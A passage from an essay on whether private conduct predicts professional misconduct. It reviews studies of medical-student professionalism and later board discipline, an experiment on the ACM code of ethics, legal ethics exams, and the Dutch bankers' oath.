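In Connecticut, being male raised the chance of discipline about as much as bad credit did, yet nobody proposes to keep men out of the law. A supporter of a broad code can reply that people choose to commit adultery but do not choose their sex. That is a fair point about blame, but it abandons the argument that private conduct matters because it predicts misconduct. A regulator that acts on one risk factor and ignores another of the same size because only the first is blameworthy is punishing the private wrong itself.

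### Conduct in training

Supporters of character tests often cite research on medical students. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared the student files of 235 doctors whom state boards had later disciplined with those of 469 classmates who had not been disciplined, all from three American medical schools. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined collected any negative comments about the students' professional behaviour, and found a significant problem in 39% of the disciplined doctors' files and 19% of the others.

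After adjusting for factors such as grades, the odds of facing discipline were three times as high for unprofessional students as for others. People often summarise this as "three times as likely", but odds are not the same as percentages. The clearest warning sign was repeated irresponsibility, which appeared in the files of 20 disciplined doctors and 4 of the others. With so few cases, the true odds ratio for irresponsibility could plausibly be from about 2 to 40.

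This evidence is about students' conduct in training, not their private lives. The irresponsible students had failed to turn up reliably at clinics or follow up on patients' care, and others had argued with teachers who criticised them. These are early signs of bad work, and a narrow code lets a medical school act on them at once because patients already depend on what students do.

Later studies support the link between behaviour in training and in practice. Krupat, Dienstag and Padrino (2020), in *Do professionalism lapses in medical school predict problems in residency*, found that graduates who had appeared before a medical school's review board over their professional conduct were more likely than matched graduates to be sued by patients or sanctioned by regulators. Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues (2008), in *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary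 Action*, followed 66,171 American specialists in internal medicine. Of those whose supervisors had rated their professionalism as low, about 2.1% later faced discipline, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

Even among doctors who received the worst ratings from supervisors for their behaviour at work over years of training, about 98 in 100 were not disciplined later. How a doctor behaves in a marriage is probably no better a guide to later discipline.

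Some reformers want to use this research more widely. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations* recommends that boards ask applicants about discipline during medical school, and cites the character test for lawyers as a model. Asking about past discipline is a sensible way to decide whom to watch. But the lawyers' test is a poor model because it collects mostly private information, and Connecticut's experience suggests that most of it is of little use.

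Every study that uses discipline to measure bad work has a further problem, because boards also punish some private conduct. Of the 740 violations by the doctors in the 2005 study, 46 were criminal convictions, and some of these may have had nothing to do with patients. If a board disciplines doctors for private offences, those who commit them will have more discipline on their records even if they treat patients well.

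### Whether a code or an oath changes decisions

What codes cover matters less if they have no effect on behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development*, tested the ACM's code on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. About half were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code, and saw a short version of it. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

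The professional code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One case was based on an engineer who took self-driving car software home from Waymo. Participants could download data to a personal drive or stay late at the office, and about one in ten professionals chose to download it, with or without the professional code.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. On another question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code picked one of the two answers, against 50% of those without it, but the gap was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The control group had also received a mild ethical prompt, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general one. Participants were answering a questionnaire, with no boss or deadline pressing them to go against the code. McNamara and colleagues cite six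 earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

One accidental finding was more encouraging. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software disguised the pollution from diesel cars during official tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing. Vivid examples may teach more than a list of principles, but the researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and the students who did may have differed in other ways.

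Knowing the rules may not be enough to prevent misconduct among lawyers either. Most American states require them to pass a separate exam on professional ethics, and each state sets its own pass mark. Karp (2020) compared states in a commentary for the legal news site JURIST and found no relationship between the pass mark and ethical violations. The comparison is crude because states also differ in how hard they look for violations.

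The best field evidence comes from the Netherlands, which introduced an oath for bankers after the financial crisis. Senior executives had to swear it from 2013, and the law later extended it to other staff. Employees who break it can face disciplinary proceedings. The researchers Tom Loonen and Mark Rutgers interviewed 800 bankers and found that two-thirds of those who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

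Weitzel and Kirchler measured advisers' behaviour, which is more informative than their reported feelings. They sent trained auditors to 201 Dutch financial advisers with a question on which the bank's interests conflicted with the customer's. According to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *Moral nudges and financial advice*, some auditors mentioned the banker's oath before asking for advice, others mentioned ethics but not the oath, and a control group mentioned neither. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor had mentioned the oath, though the effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted.

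This experiment shows that a customer who brings up the oath may get better advice. It also suggests that the oath has less influence on an adviser when nobody mentions it. Few patients or clients would think to quote a professional code at the start of an appointment, and some would find it embarrassing. The experiment did not test whether swearing an oath makes bankers more honest, because the law required all the advisers to swear it and there was no comparison group.

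### Which premises the evidence supports

Supporters of a broad code are right that private and professional conduct are related. Four sets of results all count against a defender of a narrow code who claims that infidelity is unrelated to honesty at work. But the link is far too weak to justify a regulator removing unfaithful practitioners to protect clients, and too weak to make a censure for infidelity a useful warning to clients about someone's work.

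Much of the dispute about private conduct now concerns subjects that these studies do not cover. None tests whether a nurse who writes contemptuously about transgender people treats transgender patients worse, or whether a doctor who is violent at home is more dangerous to patients than other doctors. Regulators may be right to assume that violence is a much stronger signal than adultery, but results about a dating website are not evidence for that. The studies also cannot settle whether private scandals reduce public trust, because they measured what practitioners did rather than what patients thought.

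Defenders of a narrow code also rely on an untested premise, that reputation and peer censure keep practitioners honest. The Dutch experiment measured the effect of a reminder and the computing experiment that of reading a document, but neither involved colleagues who would find out what participants chose. Neither could test Luegenbiehl and Davis's claim that each engineer risks less by refusing when others refuse too. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare workplaces or professions where nearly everyone follows a code with similar ones where few do.
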